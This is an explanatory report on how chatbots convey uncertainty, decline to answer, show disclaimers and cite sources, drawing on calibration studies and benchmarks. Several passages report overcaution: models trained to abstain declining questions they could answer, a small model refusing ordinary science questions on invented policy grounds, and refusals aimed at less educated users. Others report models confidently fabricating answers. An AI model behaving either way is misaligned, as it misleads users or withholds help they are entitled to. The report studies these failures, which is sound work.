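Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They had the model attempt each question 50 times, and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the success rate across all 50 and that attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the target was 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then trained the model on an equal number of examples at each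 confidence level.

With this preparation, the ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on general questions. Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC on general questions rising from 0.69 to 0.71. Wang and colleagues also report that the reward alone did not improve discrimination during one training run, but in their final results it gave an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

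Other researchers have changed the signal. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it states at the end. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses no stated figure, and its reward instead encourages a model's correct answers to agree with each other and its wrong answers to differ. This directly targets the repeated error that semantic entropy misses. The method needs an answer key, so it is hardest to apply to obscure questions for which nobody has written one.

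### What reaches the reader

Even when a model's internal probabilities contain useful information, its explanations may not pass it on. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities:

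| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The study used questions chosen to span a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these.

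#### Hedges and length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that sounded surer, which suggests that they understood the hedges. But their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, even though people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw only the answer and the hedge (an average AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.57).

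Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that matched its wording to its internal confidence might therefore give readers a fairer impression, though the researchers only simulated one from existing responses.

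The matched wording did not help participants answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most lacked the subject knowledge to find the right answer when they doubted the model's. Someone at home could check other sources, so warranted doubt may help them more than it helped the participants.

Hedges improved people's answers in a study of medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered the questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. They also relied less on its wrong answers and answered more questions correctly.

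Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges based on this study. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users. For example, a hedge on a correct answer could discourage someone from following good medical advice.

#### Confident wording in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimated how often confident wording would lead people to rely on a wrong answer. They combined two measurements:

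overreliance risk = share of people who rely on a confidently worded answer × share of confidently worded answers that are wrong

These are the first two factors in the simple model of harm, acceptance and error, applied only to answers that sound certain.

To measure errors, the researchers gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 7,494 MMLU questions in each language, and prompted the models to include expressions of certainty or uncertainty in their answers. To measure reliance, they recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both English and their other language, with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

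| | English | French | German | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% | 65.42% |
| GPT-4o: confident answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% | 40.5% |

For GPT-4o in Japanese, for example, the risk is 78.91% × 14.85%, or 11.72%, so people would rely on a wrong answer in about 12 of every 100 confidently worded answers. For the small Llama model, the average is about 40 in 100, mainly because it was wrong much more often.

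The risk was highest in Japanese even though GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. Most of its Japanese expressions of certainty were weak, as is normal in that language. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because they treated the hedge as style. A company that translated its chatbot's English hedges word for word could therefore give Japanese readers less protection than it intended.

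The risk figures are estimates, since nobody observed people accepting these wrong answers. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions, and participants never saw the answers. Someone who read a full answer might notice something odd in it, or be more convinced by a long explanation. The models have also improved since 2024. The estimates are more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how often people are misled today.

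### What an honest figure cannot do

Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot can mislead a novice. Suppose it gives ten answers with 90% confidence, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one is probably false. Nothing distinguishes a false answer from the others, and a person who rejected all ten would lose about nine true ones. A developer could have the chatbot withhold answers below a chosen confidence, but a threshold of 90% or lower would still let the false answer through.

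The figure is more useful for deciding which answers to check. In the earlier example, a mistake cost £200, and a check took £4 of time and found half of all errors. Checking a 90% answer would save £10 on average, and checking a 99% answer would save £1. A novice whose checks find only a fifth of errors would save £4 on the 90% answer, which only covers the cost of the check. An honest confidence figure therefore gives the most help to people who already know how to check.

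Words are a less precise way to convey confidence, because people interpret them differently. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
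| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Most likely" and "I am sure" had the same effect, even though "most likely" openly allows for a mistake. "Pretty sure" and "quite sure" were 40 points apart. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. In the cross-language study, even people asked to classify phrases as weak, moderate or strong reached only fair to moderate agreement.

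Percentages avoid some of this ambiguity and let a model make finer distinctions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose between "low", "medium" and "high", its AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when it stated a percentage. But a percentage can make a poor estimate look like a measurement, and a user can't tell whether a chatbot that states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time or 75% of the time.

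Hedges also lose their value if they appear on every answer. A chatbot that always adds "I may be wrong" has the same defect as a model that always states 70%, because the phrase is as common on right answers as on wrong ones. The Japanese results suggest that readers learn to discount routine hedges, although that habit comes from a lifetime of using the language, not from using one chatbot. A cautious developer might add a hedge to every answer about medicines, but patients would see the same hedge beside hundreds of correct doses, so it would not help them notice a wrong one.

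## Declining to answer when unsure

A chatbot that is 60% sure of the deadline for a driver's parking appeal can give the date with a hedge or say that it doesn't know. Abstaining protects the driver from a wrong date, even if they would have ignored or misread the hedge. But it also withholds the right date six times out of ten.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for a test state a confidence level, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

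average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 100%:

| Stated threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
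| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

The first version of the paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, under which guessing always has a better expected score than declining to answer.

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want language models to be told it too. If the penalty is secret, a model that guesses often will outscore a more cautious one only if the penalty turns out to be small, so developers can keep disagreeing about which model is better. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

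This ability is called behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by raising the confidence threshold for answering and counting the errors, without asking the model to state its confidence. At a threshold of 90%, for example, no more than about 10% of the answers it gives should be wrong.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same rule during training, with a penalty that depends on the subject. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which puts the threshold at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts it at about 99%.

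### Why one threshold cannot suit every user

Ideally, the penalty for an error might reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The following extension of their rule is only an illustration of how much the user matters.

Suppose a right answer brings the user a benefit B, and a wrong answer causes a loss L if the user accepts it and nothing if they reject it. The user accepts a wrong answer with probability a, and always accepts a right one. Answering is then better than abstaining when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × a × L, which means:

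answer only if p > aL / (B + aL)

If a correct answer has a benefit of 1 and a wrong answer that the user accepts has a loss of 9, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold that depends on the user. The threshold is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%, for an expert who accepts 20% of wrong answers, and 9/10, or 90%, for a novice who accepts all of them.

If the model is 75% sure, the expert gains 0.30 on average from an answer and the novice loses 1.50. A developer who sets the threshold for answering at 64% therefore harms the novice, and one who sets it at 90% withholds useful answers from the expert. A vulnerable user loses more from an accepted error and so needs a higher threshold. If the loss is 99 instead of 9, the novice's threshold is 99%.

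A model can rarely distinguish one kind of user from another, since a nurse and a worried parent may ask about a dose in the same words. It could ask users which kind they are, but people can't report how many false answers they accept, and guessing from someone's spelling or schooling risks the unequal treatment that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. A developer who cannot tell users apart has some reason to choose the higher threshold, because answering a novice does more harm than withholding the answer from an expert, five times as much in this example.

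### How developers train a model to abstain

One way to teach a model to decline is to train it on examples. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method of this kind called R-Tuning. Researchers first have the model answer the training questions and mark its answers. They then train it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. When they test the finished model, they count "unsure" as an abstention.

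Another approach uses reinforcement learning. TruthRL gives the model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward r between the two for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining therefore set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75% respectively.

This kind of training usually samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it can't reinforce abstaining if none of the sampled answers abstains. Researchers can get around this by first teaching the model to say "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with medical exam questions. One replaces a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know",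 and the other replaces only the answers to questions that the model had got wrong. The random version teaches the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, which the model has to learn from the rewards.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abstaining too much, which *KARL* (2026) calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, the sampled answers to many questions are all either wrong or abstentions, so abstaining repeatedly scores highest and the model does it more and more. Once every sampled answer to a question is "I don't know", all the answers score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question.

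#### Caution that spreads too far

Even when this training works on familiar questions, it can make a model far too cautious on others. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and also tested it on three other sets.

| Training (figures are the share of questions answered correctly) | Pararel | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Natural Questions (Google searches) | SciQ (school science) |
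|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with semantic entropy | 35.1% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 46.4% |
| An and Xu's method | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lowered the model's score by about 8 points on the questions it was trained on, but by 42 on general knowledge and 51 on school science. Judging by the other published scores, most of the lost answers became abstentions rather than mistakes, so the model would have told users it didn't know the answers to questions it could answer before the training.

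An and Xu's own method scores each answer separately. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", and software groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least half of the ten agree with it, and "unsure" if fewer do. It also earns a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could score well by repeating the same mistake and marking it "sure". The method preserved much more of the model's knowledge, although accuracy still fell by 13 points on school science and 15 on the Google searches.

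These models were small, and the leading developers may have better methods and certainly have more varied training questions. But no developer can train a model on every subject that users ask about. The result suggests that a developer who uses trivia to teach a model to abstain when unsure should test separately whether it does so on other subjects, such as housing benefit.

Developers can also train a second system to decide which of the model's answers to release, without changing the model itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this option with training the model. A simpler alternative is to put the scoring rule in the prompt, which a company can do with a model it doesn't control. However, models do not always follow such instructions, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday showed.

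### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. The paper traces this to features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active for any question and pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. When the question mentions something the model has learned well, a "known entity" feature becomes active and suppresses this default, so the model answers.

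In one experiment, a model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to answer one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model replied fairly consistently that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

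The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Recognising a name is therefore a poor guide to whether the model knows the fact the user wants. This would help explain why models in Fan and colleagues' experiment guessed more about obscure real works than about invented ones. It also suggests that convincing errors will be common when users ask about an obscure detail of something well known, such as how a common painkiller interacts with a rare drug.

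Anthropic's researchers studied short prompts and acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Later work found related behaviour in other models, but with a different sequence of events.

#### A signal that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten openly available models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the test questions could not be answered, for instance because the accompanying passage lacked the necessary fact. Just before a model produced its first word, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely token that would begin an answer and the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

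On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Their preference for answering was usually weaker on these questions than on answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81). The models therefore contained useful information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often answered anyway.

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. The parts that promote answering tended to act earlier than those that promote abstaining. The latter took effect mainly in the last fifth of the layers, by which point they were often too weak to stop the model from answering.

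Strengthening the parts that favour abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program that read the activity of the relevant parts separately and decided whether the model should answer worked better. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own, and it cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. A developer can therefore reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, if the model already contains the right information.

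In Anthropic's account, a model starts out inclined to abstain and familiarity removes that inclination, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe a tendency to answer that builds up first and a late correction that produces abstention. Both could be right, since the models and questions were different. Neither mechanism offers much protection against a model that has learned a falsehood as fact. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study does not cover errors such as giving an outdated tax threshold.

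Models also vary in how readily they decline to answer when a subject is unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well models recognise people's names, found that refusals generally became more common as recognition fell. But some models never refused and always produced a confident-looking biography.

### The trade-off in current models

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures both what models know and how often they guess. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Each question should require an expert's knowledge, and the developers tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Models have no web search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

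The benchmark reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it did not get right. The rest are partly correct answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with a penalty of 1.

In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference between the two scores means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, so even the leading model gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer.

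Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores in the published rankings, the lowest of which is 64. If Carbon's net score is no higher than 64, then with its 4% hallucination rate it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
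|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | At most about 65 | Between 1 and 4 | At least 33 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave at least 14 more right answers per 100 than Carbon, and at least eight more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on who is asking. With the invented figures used earlier, each right answer gains the user 1 point, and each wrong one loses the novice 9 points and the expert 1.8 on average. Over 100 of these questions, Fable would leave the novice 29 points worse off than having no answers. Carbon would leave the novice better off even if it were right only 30% of the time. Fable would leave the expert about 57 points better off, and Carbon would beat that only if its accuracy were above about 60%.

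On everyday questions, both models would make far fewer mistakes and the difference between them would matter less. Ordinary users also don't tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, so either model might guess more in normal use.

A low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model has learned little. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply reply "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to assess whether it has learned enough to answer. The net score has a related flaw. A model that declined every question would get 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark was launched in 2025.

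When the benchmark launched a year ago, the best net score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The current version should be harder, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, but the best model now gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as GPT-5 did.

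Even when a model often declines to answer, the answers it does give can be unreliable. In another run of OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. But GPT-5-thinking-mini got only 22% right, so 54% of the answers it gave were wrong and would mislead a user who believed them.

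### What abstention costs

A chatbot that declines to answer too often is useless. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to write short descriptions of people, businesses, paintings and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each request named three details to include, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. Three models declined about half of the requests: GPT-oss-20B (56%), GPT-5-mini (50%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%).

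Declining prevented errors. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote a description that broadly fitted the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined 31% of the requests, and in 30% it wrote about something else or invented the subject's identity. Gemma declined under 3% and made such errors in 59%. But a model can decline often and still answer questions it should have declined, as GPT-oss-20B did. Half of the descriptions it attempted did not match their subject. GPT-5 declined only 10% of the requests, and 8% of its attempts failed in this way. All of these models have since been replaced, and newer ones may be better at choosing which requests to decline.

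It is hard to tell from such figures how many abstentions were mistakes. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on both answerable questions and questions with no supported answer, many of the latter about invented people or events.

| Model | Declined, no supported answer | Declined, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.5% | 5.7% |
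| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 0.1% |

Qwen3 8B has a perfect record on the unanswerable questions, but it also declined to answer some answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call those abstentions unnecessary, which is a little harsh, because the model answered only 34% of the answerable questions correctly and would probably have got many of the others wrong. The results on the unanswerable questions may overstate how well the models recognize their own ignorance. A simple program that used only words and letters could usually tell these questions from the rest, so the models may have reacted to their style. Changing the prompt also altered Llama 3 8B's overall score by as much as 16 points.

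The study also distinguished abstention from refusal on policy grounds. The small model Qwen2.5 1.5B refused to answer 67% of the questions on policy grounds, even though they covered ordinary subjects such as science and general knowledge. A user who reads that a chatbot is not allowed to discuss something may conclude that the subject is dangerous or forbidden, when the chatbot just has no answer.

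#### What the user does next

The threshold formula assumed that abstaining has no effect on the user, but someone who gets no answer may go on to ask a pharmacist, or to read a forum full of bad advice. If V is the average value of whatever the user does next, the formula becomes:

answer only if p > (V + aL) / (B + aL)

Suppose that when the model declines to answer, users turn to a poor source that leaves them worse off by 0.5 on average. The expert's threshold then falls from 64% to 46%, and the novice's from 90% to 85%. A doubtful answer can therefore be better than none, as Robert Wachter argued about people who struggle to get medical care. But the novice's threshold falls only slightly in this example, because believing a wrong answer does much more harm than using the poor source.

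#### Partial answers

A model that is unsure of one detail may know other things that would help. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model asked for a birthday could reply "Sometime in autumn", but right-or-wrong marking encourages it to bluff with an exact date. A model may also be unsure how much a carer can claim but certain that a benefit for carers exists. If it said only "I don't know", the carer would not learn about the benefit. Behavioural calibration would avoid this because it requires the model to give the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold, which can mean mentioning the benefit without giving a figure.

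Declining whole questions also does little to prevent errors in single details. In the test by Robertson and colleagues, about 40% of the responses from the more capable models had exactly one of the three requested details wrong or missing. These models recognised the person they were asked about, so they had no reason to decline. A reader who already knew the person's occupation and birthplace would see that both were correct, and might trust the invented number of children as well.

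#### Unequal coverage

Abstention affects some users more than others. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system which answers only about familiar names will decline more often when people ask about lesser-known ones. For example, it may answer a Londoner's question about their council's hardship fund but decline the same question from someone in a small town.

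This differs from the refusals to less educated foreign users, where Claude Opus had answered the same questions for other people. Here the model is less accurate about the small town, so making it answer would produce more errors for the people who live there. A lower threshold for answering can't make the model more accurate, though better training data or retrieval might.

### Telling the user where to look

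Robertson and colleagues recommend what they call constructive abstention, in which a model that declines to answer explains how the user can find reliable information. In the parking example, the chatbot could reply that it is not sure of the deadline, but that the deadline should be on the notice and the driver can confirm it on the council's website.

The case for pointing users to another source is strongest for naive users. An expert who gets a bare "I don't know" can usually think of another source, but a novice may not know that an official one exists. In the formula, a good pointer raises V, the value of what the user does next. If it turns a loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5, the threshold for answering rises from 85% to 95% for the novice and from 46% to 82% for the expert. A chatbot that gives good pointers can therefore abstain more often, and this effect is larger for the expert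 than for the novice.

Robertson and colleagues proposed the idea but did not test it, and their benchmark scores a bare refusal the same as one that directs the user to a good source. The closest evidence from people is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers. But those participants still received an answer, so the result doesn't show whether people would follow directions to a source if they received no answer. They might instead rephrase the question until the chatbot answers, or switch to one that always does. An experiment would need to record where people went next, whether they found the right answer, and how long it took them.

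The directions can also be wrong. One model in the Oxford trial, for example, gave foreign phone numbers. A chatbot is more likely to be right about a national health service than about a village charity, so its directions may be least reliable on the obscure subjects where it most needs to abstain. It can avoid inventing a name or number by suggesting a kind of source, such as "the pharmacist who dispensed it", which still gives most people somewhere to start.

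Some people can't use a referral to another source, even a good one. A person who is housebound, frightened or unable to read the official website may have turned to a chatbot because other sources had already failed to help. For someone in severe distress, a list of places to look could feel like another rejection. These users may need the chatbot to keep helping, for example by asking a question whose answer would resolve its uncertainty or by helping them write down what to ask a doctor.

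## Warnings, cited sources and responsibility for errors

A chatbot that gives a driver the wrong deadline for a parking appeal may also show a warning that it can make mistakes. The warning helps only if it appears and the driver notices it, understands it, connects it with the date in that answer, and then checks the date.

Suppose that a warning appears on 90% of answers, 60% of users notice it, 90% of those understand it, 30% of those connect it with the answer in front of them, and 40% of those check the answer. These invented figures multiply to about 6%, the share of cases in which the warning leads to a check. Showing the warning on every answer would raise that share only to 6.5%, while doubling the 30% who connect it with the answer would raise it to nearly 12%. A general warning does little to help users make that connection, because it is the same on right and wrong answers.

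### General warnings

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models add a medical disclaimer. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked models released since 2022 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model said outright that it was not medically qualified.

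| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The starting point is uncertain because it comes from one model. That model added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines, even though a user can act on a wrong figure about a medicine within minutes.

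Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The 2025 figure does not fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the kind of image, and weighting the four 2025 models equally would give an average of about 10%.

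The researchers used the programming interface, so they did not see the standing warning that ChatGPT shows its users. They also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. That is reasonable, but "ask a pharmacist before you take this" gives a patient more to act on than "I am an AI".

Some later counts are much higher. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of ten models on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 written answers, including all of those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the question included an image, the rate fell to 28%, and those two models added none. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about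 mammograms. The rate probably depends on the version of the model, the wording of the question and what the researchers count as a disclaimer, so the fall to 1% does not describe medical answers in general.

Disclaimers would be most useful if they appeared more often on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional patients. For DeepSeek R1, the rate of disclaimers in each case was almost unrelated to the rate of potentially harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers were more common for images that showed serious disease, but an answer about a serious disease is not necessarily doubtful. A model may be right about an obvious tumour and wrong about a harmless-looking mole.

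#### Lower trust, same influence

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings change what people believe. In the first experiment, most of the 603 American adults read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read an unrelated article. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

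Some participants saw ChatGPT's own warning after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This warning had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how much the article influenced them. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes make false claims. The passage lowered their general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had no warning.

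A second experiment, with 620 people, used a longer warning that specifically mentioned invented statistics, quotations and experts. The new article contained such inventions, including a fictitious professor and conference. The warning again reduced trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The result for influence is less clear-cut than in the first experiment, because the estimate was a small reduction (p = 0.071) that a larger experiment might have confirmed.

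Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became more suspicious of AI but knew too little economics to see which arguments were wrong. A naive user who has read that chatbots invent things is in much the same position when a chatbot tells them a pension rule.

Agreeing with an economic theory is different from accepting a wrong date, and the researchers edited the articles to make them more effective. But the experiment gave the warnings an advantage by putting each on its own page. In ordinary use, a warning may be a line of small print that people have seen hundreds of times.

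Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Medical students know more medicine than most patients do, so lack of knowledge may not be the only reason such a warning can have no effect.

General labels can also reduce belief in true statements. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people judged headlines less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether or not the headlines were true.

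### How answers with sources go wrong

Unlike a general warning, a link gives the reader somewhere to check. But a chatbot that uses retrieval has to complete several steps before it can show a link, and each step can introduce an error.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search for pages | The software finds a poor source | An old page gives last year's deadline |
| Select passages | The software leaves out a condition | The extract omits an exception for Scotland |
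| Summarise them | The model misreads or wrongly combines them | The answer merges two companies with similar names |
| Attach a link | The page does not support the sentence | The link leads to an article on the right subject that never mentions the claim |

A poor source is hard for a novice to detect because the link works and the page contains the claim. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported one such case. Two months later, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found a similar problem with sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). A reader who opens such a link and finds the claim there may become more confident in it. The reader has to know something about the outlet to reject the claim.

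Someone who reads the linked page carefully can catch a claim it does not support. These errors seem to be common. Fan and colleagues found many in models' answers to difficult questions about research papers, even when the models could search the web. In *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, Bonk (2026) mentions a study that found the same fault in AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for searches.

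#### The audit of news answers

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit of answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. According to ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

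*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the main results:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

That headline is misleading because an answer with a significant issue could still be true, for example if its only problem is a bad link. The 20% figure is more relevant to a reader who wants to know what happened, though a bad link does make a false answer harder to catch.

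Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU (2025) described the problem in its press release as systemic and not tied to any language, market or assistant. Problems may well have appeared everywhere, but these figures suggest that the choice of assistant made a large difference.

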